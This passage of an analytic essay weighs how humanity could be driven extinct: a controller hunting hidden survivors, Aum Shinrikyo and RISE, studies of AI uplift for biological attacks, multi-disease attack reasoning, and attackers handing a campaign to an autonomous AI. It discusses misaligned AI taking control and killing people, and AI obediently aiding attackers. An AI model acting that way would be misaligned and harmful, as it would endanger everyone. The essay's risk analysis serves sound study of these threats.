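This answer is partly true by definition, which limits what it can prove. If control means being able to do anything to anyone, it includes being able to kill everyone. The difficult question is whether an attacker could get that kind of control over people it hadn't found. In the Dutch example, the government escaped to London, and the occupation ended within five years because Germany had enemies it couldn't defeat. People may also surrender more readily when they expect to live. An attacker known to want everyone dead would give them no reason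 to stop fighting, so it would have to conceal its aim or win outright.

The point about time is much stronger. Suppose 100 groups are in hiding, and whoever controls the world has a 5% chance each year of finding and killing any given group. After 50 years, each group has a 92% chance of being dead, but the chance that all 100 are dead is only about 1 in 3,000. That chance rises to 55% after 100 years and over 99% after 200. The figures are invented, and they assume no group splits up or gets better at hiding. Still, they show how a mediocre pursuer with enough time could kill every group, even if a very good one could not do so quickly.

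RAND has also studied something closer to the route that the Observatory accused it of missing. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes work with Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, on how AI could gradually erode people's control over their own choices. Boudreaux warns that there might be no clear moment when they lose it. This work concerns human agency, and for its loss to lead to extinction, an AI would still have to want people dead or not care whether they lived.

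### Human controllers

The Observatory meant its argument to cover human attackers as well as misaligned AI. It praised RAND for focusing on what AI could do, because an AI capable of taking control would be dangerous "either because of misalignment or because of bad actor risk". In principle, a human who used AI to gain permanent control of the world would be in the same position as an AI that had taken control itself.

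Few human attackers would get that far. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* points out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, as part of an argument that an AI trained to imitate people would be very unlikely to do so either. History is weaker evidence about people with advanced AI, which nobody in the past had. But the reply doesn't apply to a small group that attacks without first taking power. Such a group would have to kill people while the world was still resisting, which is the situation RAND studied.

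Even a human who gained control would have less time than an AI. In the example of the 100 hidden groups, a ruler who held power for 50 years would almost certainly fail, so the campaign would need successors who wanted the same thing. If each ruler lasted 25 years, a 200-year campaign would take eight rulers and seven successions. If each new ruler had an 80% chance of continuing the killing, the campaign would have about a one in five chance of lasting that long. Even 80% seems high, since every successor would have to want the whole species dead, including any children of their own.

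An attacker would also have trouble keeping human helpers. The people who carried out past genocides generally expected their own side to survive. In a campaign to kill everyone, the killers would die too, and at some point they would realize this. A ruler could deceive them for a time, but would eventually need machines that could finish the killing without them. An AI that relied on human killers would have the same problem, so it would have an advantage here only if it had better machines.

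A human ruler could extend the campaign beyond their own lifetime by leaving an AI to continue it. The Observatory's argument would then apply in full, but the controller with unlimited time would again be an AI.

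## Aum Shinrikyo and other groups that wanted to end humanity

A private group that wanted to kill everyone would have to start without an army, a chemical industry or power over anyone but its own members. A few groups have started from that position, and the best documented is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. Aum had money, trained scientists and about five years to work. It killed around 20 people with nerve gas before the police broke it up.

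### How Aum rose and fell

Asahara Shoko, a partially sighted acupuncturist, started Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga and meditation class with fifteen followers. By 1987 he was warning of a coming catastrophe, which he thought Aum could avert if enough people became enlightened. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* describes how the group then turned to violence. In 1988 a follower died during ascetic exercises and the leaders hid the death. When another member decided to go public the next year, they had him killed. Asahara justified the murder as a kindness, saying it saved the victim from the terrible karma of betraying the truth. Later that year followers killed a lawyer who was investigating the group, along with his wife and baby son.

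In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all of them lost badly. Asahara received 1,700 of about 500,000 votes, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Former members told the subcommittee's staff that some of his own followers hadn't voted for him. Soon afterwards he announced that an apocalypse was now inevitable and that only the few who followed his teachings would survive it. Aum began making weapons that spring. In Bleek's account, its members first hoped to avert the apocalypse, then to survive it, and finally to hasten it.

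Aum had money and skilled members to pursue its aims. Senate staff reported that its net worth grew from about $4.3 million in 1989, when the Tokyo government registered it as a religion, to about $1 billion in 1995. The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo* gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion and attributes the money to new members' savings, tax-exempt businesses staffed by members, fraud and extortion. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, about 1,100 of whom had left their families to live in its communes. Its senior figures included doctors, lawyers and scientists, many from elite universities.

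Even so, every attempt to use the biological weapons failed, and Aum turned to chemical weapons instead. Much of what outsiders know about these failures comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, attributes the failures about equally to Aum's bungling and the difficulty of the task. The group started projects on Asahara's whims and had a short attention span. Several members, for example, went to an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines. Senior disciples competed for Asahara's favour, and many of them didn't know how far the weapons work extended. Asahara decided that American officials had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

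The police missed several chances to stop Aum. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the group was building a weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its facilities, then resumed the work in earnest in 1992. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell at one of its buildings. Police collected samples but didn't test them until after the Tokyo attack. Japanese law made officials reluctant to investigate registered religions. A senior American official told Senate staff that Aum's members "weren't on our radar screen".

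In June 1994 Aum released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a case against the group, and killed seven people. Nobody established Aum's involvement at the time. The police began to prepare raids only after members kidnapped and killed a follower's brother in February 1995, apparently for money. On 20 March Aum attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, probably to disrupt those raids. The attack killed at least 14 people and made more than 5,000 ill, The Independent reports.

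Police raided Aum's buildings two days later. By October they had arrested about 400 members, including most of the leaders, and 80% to 90% of members had left. Members still at large continued the violence for a time. On the evening of Asahara's arrest in May, a mail bomb injured the secretary of Tokyo's governor, whom an Aum magazine had listed among its enemies. Senate staff also blamed Aum for an attempt to assassinate Japan's chief law enforcement officer. Japan executed Asahara and twelve disciples in 2018. Aum's followers have lost the ability to act on their beliefs, but the beliefs survive. According to Jiji Press' *Aum Shinrikyo Successors Continue to Gain New Young Members*, more than 860 people joined three successor groups in the decade to 2023.

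### A chosen few

Aum's leaders did not want everyone dead. In 1993 Asahara predicted a war that one in ten people in Japan's large cities would survive, and Senate staff concluded that he meant Aum to emerge as the supreme power in the country. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) lists several motives, including fulfilling a prophecy, getting rid of rivals, stopping a court ruling and seizing the government. Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religion, interviewed members after the subway attack, some of them in prison. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) summarises his findings: they expected other people's nuclear weapons to cause the apocalypse, and hoped to be among the survivors who rebuilt the world.

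The label "apocalyptic" therefore needs care. Meggitt's *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* (2020) finds good grounds for dropping the term "apocalyptic terrorism", partly because analysts assume that apocalyptic beliefs always override a group's other motives. A better test, which FJehn takes from the philosopher Phil Torres, is whether someone would press a button that instantly killed every human. Most of Aum's members would presumably have refused, since it would have killed them too and left nobody to rule.

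RISE, a tiny American group founded by two college students in November 1971, came closer to wanting extinction. Its manifesto, according to a case study quoted in Koerner's *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (2013), held that people were destroying the planet and that the only remedy was to wipe out everyone except a small group who would live in harmony with nature. One founder imagined eight couples from the group repopulating the Earth. Tucker records that the planned target shrank from the whole world to the residents of five states around Chicago. The attack never took place because someone discovered the preparations and the founders fled to Cuba.

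If RISE had somehow succeeded, its chosen few would probably have died out, because sixteen people is far below Rodriguez's lowest estimate of a viable population, 100. Even the 1,100 people in Aum's communes would have been well inside the range where Rodriguez expects extinction to be more likely than not. A group can cause extinction unintentionally by overestimating how well its members will cope. An attacker who wants only sixteen people to live also has almost as much reason to hunt down other survivors as one who wants everyone dead.

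Wanting to survive does rule out some methods. RISE had no use for a disaster that would make the Earth uninhabitable. Aum needed more than a habitable planet, since it wanted a country to govern.

### Willing people and willing groups

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) examines whether terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate the species, whether from despair, delusion or a private philosophy. A person acting alone would find this much harder than a group would, but nearly all of the group's members would need to share the aim. People join ordinary terrorist groups for love, family loyalty or excitement, which give them little reason to help end humanity, so the group would need an ideology that called for it.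 Kallenborn and Ackerman expect far fewer ideologies than individuals to call for extermination, and they describe three of the most plausible.

| Ideology | Why humanity should end | Who would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Cathartic utopianism | A better world can begin only after this corrupt one is gone | Often a chosen few, though some believers expect all physical life to end and something immortal to remain |
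| Extreme environmentalism | Nature can flourish only without people, or without civilisation | For the Gaia Liberation Front, nobody; for RISE, a select few; for the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, people living without modern technology |
| Strong negative utilitarianism | Reducing suffering matters above all, and the dead don't suffer | Nobody |

Of these three, only strong negative utilitarianism rules out survivors in every version, and Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted it. FJehn mentions a similar, more recent case, the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, which drew on an ideology that opposes all procreation. Followers of that ideology seem to have used only conventional weapons so far.

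Having to recruit a group can make a plot to kill everyone much more likely to be discovered. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people asked to join are equally likely to agree or go to the police, and that the rest do nothing. The founder then has a one in four chance of finding two recruits before anyone reports the plot, but only about a 1 in 500 chance of finding nine. Someone who has already joined might also reveal the plot.

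Aum avoided this problem by recruiting people who wanted to become enlightened and help save the world. By the time Asahara wanted people killed, they had given up their families and savings. Roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks and murders. Bleek thinks that each crime made the next one easier for them, and that their own guilt made it harder to leave. A doctor named Nakagawa Tomomasa felt elated when Asahara chose him to help kill the lawyer. Many lower-ranking members who worked in the weapons plants probably didn't know what the plants were for.

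Far fewer people need to share the aim than do the work, and a charismatic leader can create believers instead of having to find them. This weakens Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument. However, Asahara's method may not work for literal extinction, because his disciples killed in the belief that Aum's members would be saved. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* concludes that large, sophisticated attacks need several people working together, and that keeping such complicated work secret is itself an obstacle.

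Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three pathways by which terrorists might do existential harm:

- In an existential attack, they cause the disaster themselves or provoke states into causing it.
- A spoiler sabotages efforts to prevent a disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid.
- Systemic harm is an unintended side effect. For example, a government shaken by a biological attack might restrict research so tightly that scientists couldn't respond to a later pandemic.

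An existential attack would take extraordinary ability. Sabotaging efforts to prevent a disaster would take much less, but it would matter only if the disaster were already approaching and nobody had time to try again. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, for example, governments could meet a few weeks later. None of the pathways requires a long campaign against survivors, though Kallenborn and Ackerman consider terrorists who control a superintelligence, which might exterminate people for them.

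They judge the likelihood of existential harm from terrorism to be "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". Existential harm includes the collapse of civilisation, so extinction must be even less likely. They call their ratings of the pathways preliminary, and they can study only failed attempts, because a successful one would leave nobody to study it. They also list AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably. AI has become far more capable since they wrote, so their verdict applies better to 2023 than to the coming decades.

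### What AI would have changed

Aum's scientists had some relevant training but lacked much of the specialised, practical knowledge they needed. If AI gives attackers real help, it could have filled some of these gaps. It could also have kept track of a long project better than Aum's leaders did. But Asahara would still have chosen the projects, and an obedient AI might have helped him with unpromising ones, such as the search for an earthquake machine.

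AI could also have replaced some of the recruits. In the invented example, a founder who needed two recruits instead of nine would be 128 times as likely to find them before anyone went to the police. If AI could do all of the recruits' work, the founder would need no one, and the handful of individuals who want everyone dead would become much more dangerous. This is the most important way in which AI makes history less reassuring.

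However, Aum's members provided more than labour. They gave it their savings and staffed its businesses, and without them it could hardly have won recognition as a religion. That recognition brought tax breaks and near immunity from official scrutiny. Three people with an excellent AI would lack this income and legal protection, though they would also have fewer expenses.

A smaller group would probably have been harder to find. Aum's size caused many of its troubles. Its communes quarrelled with neighbours, members' relatives organised against it, and it kidnapped people who tried to leave. But even a very small group would need premises and supplies, which AI alone doesn't provide. Senate staff found that some American companies became suspicious of Aum's orders and the sales fell through, while others didn't ask the right questions or didn't care.

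FJehn describes a 2020 model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson that helps show what partial assistance from AI might do. In the model, a bioterrorist has to spend resources on each step of devising an attack, implementing it, testing it, evading capture and expanding the operation worldwide. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that most of the current risk comes from a few powerful attackers rather than the many weak ones, but that this could change if technology made the steps much easier.

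Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak group has a 10% chance of completing each of the five steps and a powerful group has a 50% chance. A weak group then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five, and a powerful group has about a 3% chance. Among a hundred weak groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. If AI raised everyone's chances on only the first two steps, to 90%, the chance for the hundred weak groups would rise to about 8%, and for the powerful group to about 10%. Small groups could therefore matter even if AI helped with only some of the steps, as long as there were enough of them. But a hundred is far too high an estimate if most people willing to attempt this could never assemble even a weak group.

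Completing all five steps would cause a global catastrophe, but to cause extinction the attackers would still have to reach the survivors. No group has ever completed all five, so the history of failed plots is a much better guide to how likely groups are to try than to how likely they are to succeed. Aum's collapse shows how hard it would be to sustain a campaign while the state was still intact. Police entered its main commune two days after the subway attack and arrested Asahara within two months. An AI could have kept advising any members who were still free, but they would have needed a place to work, equipment and materials.

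A strike that killed most of humanity might have left no police to arrest Aum's remaining members. But those members would also have lost the donations, businesses and foreign suppliers that had kept their weapons programme going.

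## A small group using AI to plan and design a biological attack

The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, a series of letters posted in the United States in 2001, killed five people. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics early, thinks a small group could one day kill everyone. When he argued this in 2023, he began by acknowledging that it looks unlikely. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, a dam disaster in China in 1975 killed at least 25,000, and the Black Death killed at least 75 million. Judging by history, terrorists are much less dangerous than accidents or nature, and those who used biology have killed very few people.

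Kaufman expects technology to change this by steadily reducing the knowledge, talent, money and determination needed to start a catastrophic pandemic. He imagined someone getting help with the whole project from an uncensored equivalent of GPT-6, which was then years away. He also thought the number of graduate students with the necessary ability was growing quickly, even without AI.

Kaufman also expects the attackers to differ from most terrorists, who use violence for political ends. He has in mind people who sincerely believe the world would be better without humans, perhaps for the sake of animals or to end suffering. They would have no reason to kill a thousand people, because that would add to the suffering and leave humanity in place. They would wait until extinction looked achievable, so they wouldn't appear in any list of past attacks.

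This makes the argument hard to test, because we would have seen no such attacks whether the world contained thousands of these people or none. The few known cases fit the argument only partly. RISE cut its target from the whole world to five American states, and the Palm Springs bomber attacked a single clinic, so people with such views do sometimes accept smaller targets. Kaufman thinks the views are unusually common among serious, engineering-minded people, some of whom could work carefully in secret for years, but he doesn't estimate how many there are.

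### A larger pool of possible attackers

*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes a related argument from Toby Ord, who said in an interview that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people that might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" could grow thousands or millions of times larger. Very few people have such motives, but a large enough pool will probably include someone who does.

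Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill everyone if they could. If 10,000 people have the ability, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them would try. If a million people have it, the chance is 63%. This assumes that people who acquire the ability are as likely as anyone else to try. Years of scientific training might screen out some unstable people. If so, as the training became unnecessary, the chance would rise faster than the number of people with the ability. If Kaufman is right about engineers, the chance would rise more slowly than that number.

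The size of the pool also depends on how many people an attack needs. One of Kaufman's commenters said that if it takes a significant institution, there may be no omnicidal attackers. If it takes a small, organised group, there are probably very few, and if anyone could do it on a whim, "then we have a problem". The commenter thought the truth was nearer the first case. Kaufman replied that, without new precautions, one smart and reasonably dedicated person would eventually be enough.

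Kaufman's confidence rests partly on the judgement of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. The commenter became more worried on hearing this but wasn't fully convinced, because even experts tend to find a task harder than they expected once they try it. Kaufman didn't know how other specialists had reacted to Esvelt's view, but guessed that they were much less concerned.

The same commenter worried more about people who would risk the collapse of civilisation without wanting extinction, since many of them probably have far more resources than anyone who wants everyone dead.

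### Thorstad's objections

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. Thorstad looked for arguments for this number in Ord's book *The Precipice* and found hardly any. Ord asks what will happen when the circle of people able to create a global pandemic grows to include a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad objects that Ord is posing a question here instead of giving an argument. Ord also assumes that biotechnology will put extinction within reach of many people, which is what he needed to show. Thorstad also rejects the claim that Aum wanted to destroy humanity.

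Thorstad's best historical evidence is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which at its height employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. A leading expert on the programme concluded that "they really didn't get that far" towards weapons that would have changed the outcome of a battle. If 9,000 scientists couldn't manage that, a handful of people seem unlikely to do something much harder. But the comparison isn't exact, because an army needs a weapon it can aim and control. When a commenter objected to Kaufman that such weapons are unpredictable, Kaufman replied that this wouldn't bother someone who wanted everyone dead.

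In the comments on Thorstad's post, Steven Byrnes objected that Ord's estimate covers the whole century. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and nobody can have empirical evidence about it yet. The same objection applies to comparisons with Soviet science of the 1980s. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted the piece, replied that vaccines and protective equipment would improve too, so the net effect isn't obvious.

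Other commenters challenged Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's number. One traced the claim to a panel of four experts and two papers with seven authors in total. Another pointed out that Thorstad had reported only half of a result from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the subject experts' median rose from 0.7% to 1%. One per cent isn't very far from Ord's 1 in 30, especially since the tournament asked about extinction and Ord's estimate also includes other existential catastrophes. However, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, and Ord belongs to that movement, so these experts may not represent their fields.

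Peeter Laas, a gene technologist who had spent 13 years on a European government's biological advisory board, agreed with Thorstad. Laas could imagine someone starting a secret project at home, but thought that without a large and sophisticated delivery system it would never be more than "a regional incident". Kaufman replied that Laas had overlooked contagion, since a disease that spreads between people can travel much further than the attacker does.

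The pool argument gives no evidence about whether the attack would work, as Thorstad points out, and Byrnes is right that we can't tell from the past what future tools will make possible. Since 2023, researchers have begun to gather direct evidence on part of this question by testing how much AI helps people with biology.

### What AI has done for novices

Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had. For years, the standard reassurance was that attackers lacked practical laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from a book. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures some of that skill with questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of them with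 images.

The questions are difficult even for specialists. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored about 22%, teams of experts about 40%, and the best AI model of early 2025 about 45%. But a model that can identify a mistake in someone else's experiment can't necessarily guide a beginner through an experiment.

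Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI group also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible. Yet the AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' advice.

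The gains were much smaller in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, each person worked alone on five tasks that together imitated a virology project. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten participants also found no significant difference.

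The result surprised people who study the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

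The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory, with materials provided, and didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, notes that 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong.

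The models in the trial are also well over a year old. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The mid-2025 results are therefore better evidence of the gap between answering questions and doing lab work than of what a novice could do with AI now.

### Trained people and state programmes

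Moulange told Wiblin that the field had focused too much on novices, partly because students are cheap and plentiful test subjects. He thinks AI gives the most dangerous boost to people between novices and experts, such as those with a doctorate in a relevant subject. In Anthropic's own studies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped such people little and Claude 4 Opus helped them meaningfully. With Claude 4.5 Opus, they nearly reached a danger threshold the company had set in advance. A later Anthropic trial, with 33 participants, tested how well biologists with doctorates could plan a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the assessors considered none of the plans fully viable.

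These studies tested planning, and nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts. METR calls for researchers to start piloting such trials. These would be harder to run than the novice trial, because experts are difficult to recruit and it is less clear how to score original research.

Wiblin described the chance of success as rising with expertise along an S-shaped curve. People at the bottom fail even with good advice, people at the top would have succeeded anyway, and those in between gain the most from AI. Where a person falls on the curve depends on the task. For an easy attack, novices might gain the most, while for frontier science, perhaps only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to matter.

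The curve describes the gain per person, so the total added risk also depends on how many people are at each skill level. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, a trained biologist's from 20% to 50%, and a state programme's from 95% to 98%. The biologist gains 30 percentage points and the novice 0.9. If both were equally likely to try, novices would add more risk in total once they outnumbered trained biologists by more than about 33 to one. Moulange's point about the middle and Ord's about the pool are therefore compatible, and which matters more depends on how much AI helps novices.

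The suspect in the 2001 attacks belonged in the middle or above. Moulange describes him as one of the US government's top experts on the agent involved, although his guilt is not certain. If he was responsible, the deadliest small-group biological attack came from someone with more skill than most of Kaufman's imagined attackers. The low death toll would then be weak evidence of what a person with that skill could have done if he had wanted to kill everyone.

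State programmes have the most skill and money. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* says big companies and leading governments are more likely than terrorists and rogue states to have AI that can create new weapons, though terrorists and rogue states might steal a model or get past its safeguards. But the people who run a state generally want it to survive, so the attackers most able to use AI for biology have the least reason to want extinction.

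### The limits of AI as a designer

To kill more people than any known disease could, an attacker would need a new weapon. The companies distinguish developing one from making a known weapon. Anthropic judged in September, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. An outside review by MCNAIR points out that this judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with human participants.

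EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of Astra without safeguards could come up with new threats for someone who lacked specialist knowledge. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their finding that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that Astra was highly capable in biology but not a distinct step change from earlier models. So the actual GPT-6 generation, at least in the experts' test, falls short of the adviser that Kaufman imagined in 2023.

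Creative weakness in one test is little reason to expect that weakness to last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published a week after GPT-6.2's release, reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins, which usually takes specialised software. The models were used to design small proteins that attach to chosen targets, which are useful in medicine. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), laboratory tests detected binding in 35 of 322 designs (10.9%), with at least one success for each of the five targets. A specialised design program had achieved 19% in its original paper. GPT-6.2 also depended on specialised models to supply the protein sequences and choose which designs to test.

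A success rate of 11% is impressive for a general-purpose model and good enough for a company that can test hundreds of designs, but it would be much less useful to someone who couldn't run the tests. A protein that binds to a target is also far simpler than a disease that spreads among people, so the result is weak evidence about how well AI could design such a disease.

### A stronger first strike

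AI help with planning and design raises the first two factors in the risk of extinction, the chance of an attempt and the chance of mass death. Raising these two alone can greatly increase the total risk. In the earlier invented example, the threat that was unlikely to finish off the survivors had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. If AI raised the chance of an attempt from 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt would kill most people from 10% to 50%, this threat would become as dangerous as the one that pursued survivors.

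Even if an attempt were certain, and a completed attack were certain to kill most people, the total risk couldn't exceed the probability of completing the attack, which is 1% in this example.

For Kaufman's attackers, the factors also affect one another. These people would refuse to cause a disaster that left humanity alive, so a low completion probability should deter them from trying. An honest and capable AI adviser might tell them that their plan would kill billions of people but leave millions alive, in which case they should, by their own reasoning, give up. An attacker who was overconfident, or who would accept the collapse of civilisation as second best, might go ahead anyway.

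A stronger first strike can also raise the completion probability by leaving fewer survivors. By Rodriguez's estimates, an attack that left fewer than 8,000 people alive would probably lead to extinction without any follow-up.

A contagious disease can kill only the people it reaches, so making it deadlier helps an attacker only up to a point. If one person in 10,000 is completely cut off from everyone else, 800,000 people worldwide are out of its reach. A disease that killed 99% of everyone else would leave about 81 million survivors in total, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 1.6 million. Even a disease that killed every person it reached would leave the isolated 800,000, which is probably enough for humanity to survive.

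Moulange considers one technology, not yet built, an extinction-level danger. Current estimates put it more than ten years away, though some leading biologists worry that AI could bring it closer. If it could reach even isolated people, the attacker wouldn't need to pursue survivors. But Wiblin used it as his example of science so difficult that AI would meaningfully help only a state programme, so it is a weak reason to expect a small group to cause extinction any time soon.

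### Trying to act again

To reach the isolated survivors, the attackers would have to find out who was left, change their methods and attack again. AI could help with all of this in a working society, but it would have far fewer resources after a successful first strike.

The attackers would need information to find survivors. Today an AI could search phone records, satellite images and the news, but people have to keep those systems running. As those people died or stayed at home, the attackers would lose track of both the survivors and the effects of their own attack. They might not know whether a distant town had gone silent because everyone was dead or because the power was off. A deadlier attack would leave fewer survivors, but it would also disable more of the systems needed to find them.

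Changing methods would be even harder, because biological design depends on testing. In OpenAI's experiment, nearly nine in ten designs showed no binding, and it took laboratory tests to find out which ones. Attackers adapting a disease to people who had escaped the first one would also need a laboratory, along with electricity, supplies and skilled workers. In Hong and colleagues' trial, about 94% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had all the equipment and materials they needed.

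More capable AI might remove the need for skilled laboratory workers. OpenAI's system card, as Turner quotes it, describes a simulated test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without human guidance, including operating the instruments, recovering from mistakes and interpreting the data. The simulation assumed "a well-resourced and advanced facility". A small group might have access to such a facility before an attack, but it would struggle to keep one running afterwards.

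The attackers would then have to survive their own attack and reach the other survivors. Air travel would no longer spread the disease because flights would have stopped, and a group of three or four people can't visit every island and mountain valley.

A small group would have a better chance of carrying out a second attack if it acted early. Suppose the first attack killed a tenth of humanity over several months and nobody knew who was responsible. The attackers would still have electricity, suppliers and their AI, and could use what they had learned to prepare another. This is the most plausible way for AI to help a small group follow up on its first attack. But governments would also still be functioning, and would have strong reason to hunt for the attackers. People would also have learned from the first attack to keep apart, so the second would reach fewer of them.

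### Several attacks at once

The attackers could try to avoid this problem by doing everything at the start. Kaufman suggested that someone might combine several diseases, each killing different people, instead of using one that killed everybody. An AI planner could consider in advance who would survive each attack. Follow-up would be part of the original plan, so the attackers wouldn't need to observe anything or even stay alive.

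In theory, an attack with three diseases could leave only about 8,000 of 8 billion people alive, probably too few to avoid extinction. This assumes that each disease kills 99% of people and that surviving one doesn't make anyone more likely to survive another.

The commenter asked how anyone could make the diseases independent, since panic and quarantine over one would slow the others, and none could spread once the population became too sparse. Kaufman replied that he was thinking of differences in who was susceptible, in a case where nobody noticed the danger until it was too late. He agreed that if people did react, their response to one disease could slow another, as the COVID-19 lockdowns cut the spread of almost everything else in 2020.

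If the 800,000 isolated people were out of reach of all three diseases, the combined attack would leave about 808,000 survivors instead of 8,000. A fourth disease would then add few deaths, because nearly all the survivors would be people no disease had reached. To kill many more, the attackers would need a second kind of attack that could reach people despite their isolation, and a small group would have few ways of getting one.

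Preparing several attacks would also multiply the work. If a group had an independent 20% chance of success with each of three attacks, its chance of succeeding with all three would be 0.8%. Kaufman replied that this depends on how the work scales. If success with the first raised the chance for each of the others to 60%, the combined chance would be about 7%. An AI assistant could help by applying what it learned from the first project to the next. However, the attackers couldn't rehearse a worldwide attack, so if the planner had misjudged who would survive, they would find out too late to change the plan.

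## An attacker who hands the campaign to an autonomous AI

A small group that had killed most of humanity would struggle to kill everyone else, partly because its members would have to stay alive, keep their equipment working and find the survivors. They might try to leave the remaining work to an AI. In a delegated attack, a human sets the aim and an autonomous AI plans and carries out the attack, if necessary after the human has died. This would take a far more capable AI than an attacker needs for help with a first strike. In an intermediate case, a human makes the plans and the AI supplies only the skill.

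### A human planner with a skilled AI

The best-known story about a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Someone tells an extremely capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it works out that it could make more by turning all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Besides skill, the AI would need to plan ahead and understand how people might get in its way, two abilities central to Carlsmith's account of power-seeking.

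A human could supply the goals and long-term planning for an AI that is superhumanly good at industrial work but has no aims of its own and never looks beyond its current task. Someone who wants power could take charge of it, break their plan into steps it can carry out, make the difficult decisions themselves, hide the work from the authorities and use the AI in more and more places. Everyone else could end up dead or permanently powerless, as in the original story.

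Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no strategy of its own, and people spent years planning what it would do. An intelligence agency could direct a very capable AI against other governments in much the same way, but on a larger scale, while its officers decided when to act and when to hide.

It may seem to make no difference whether the planning happens in a person's head or inside the AI, since the combination can do the same harm. But depending on a human changes the attack in three ways:

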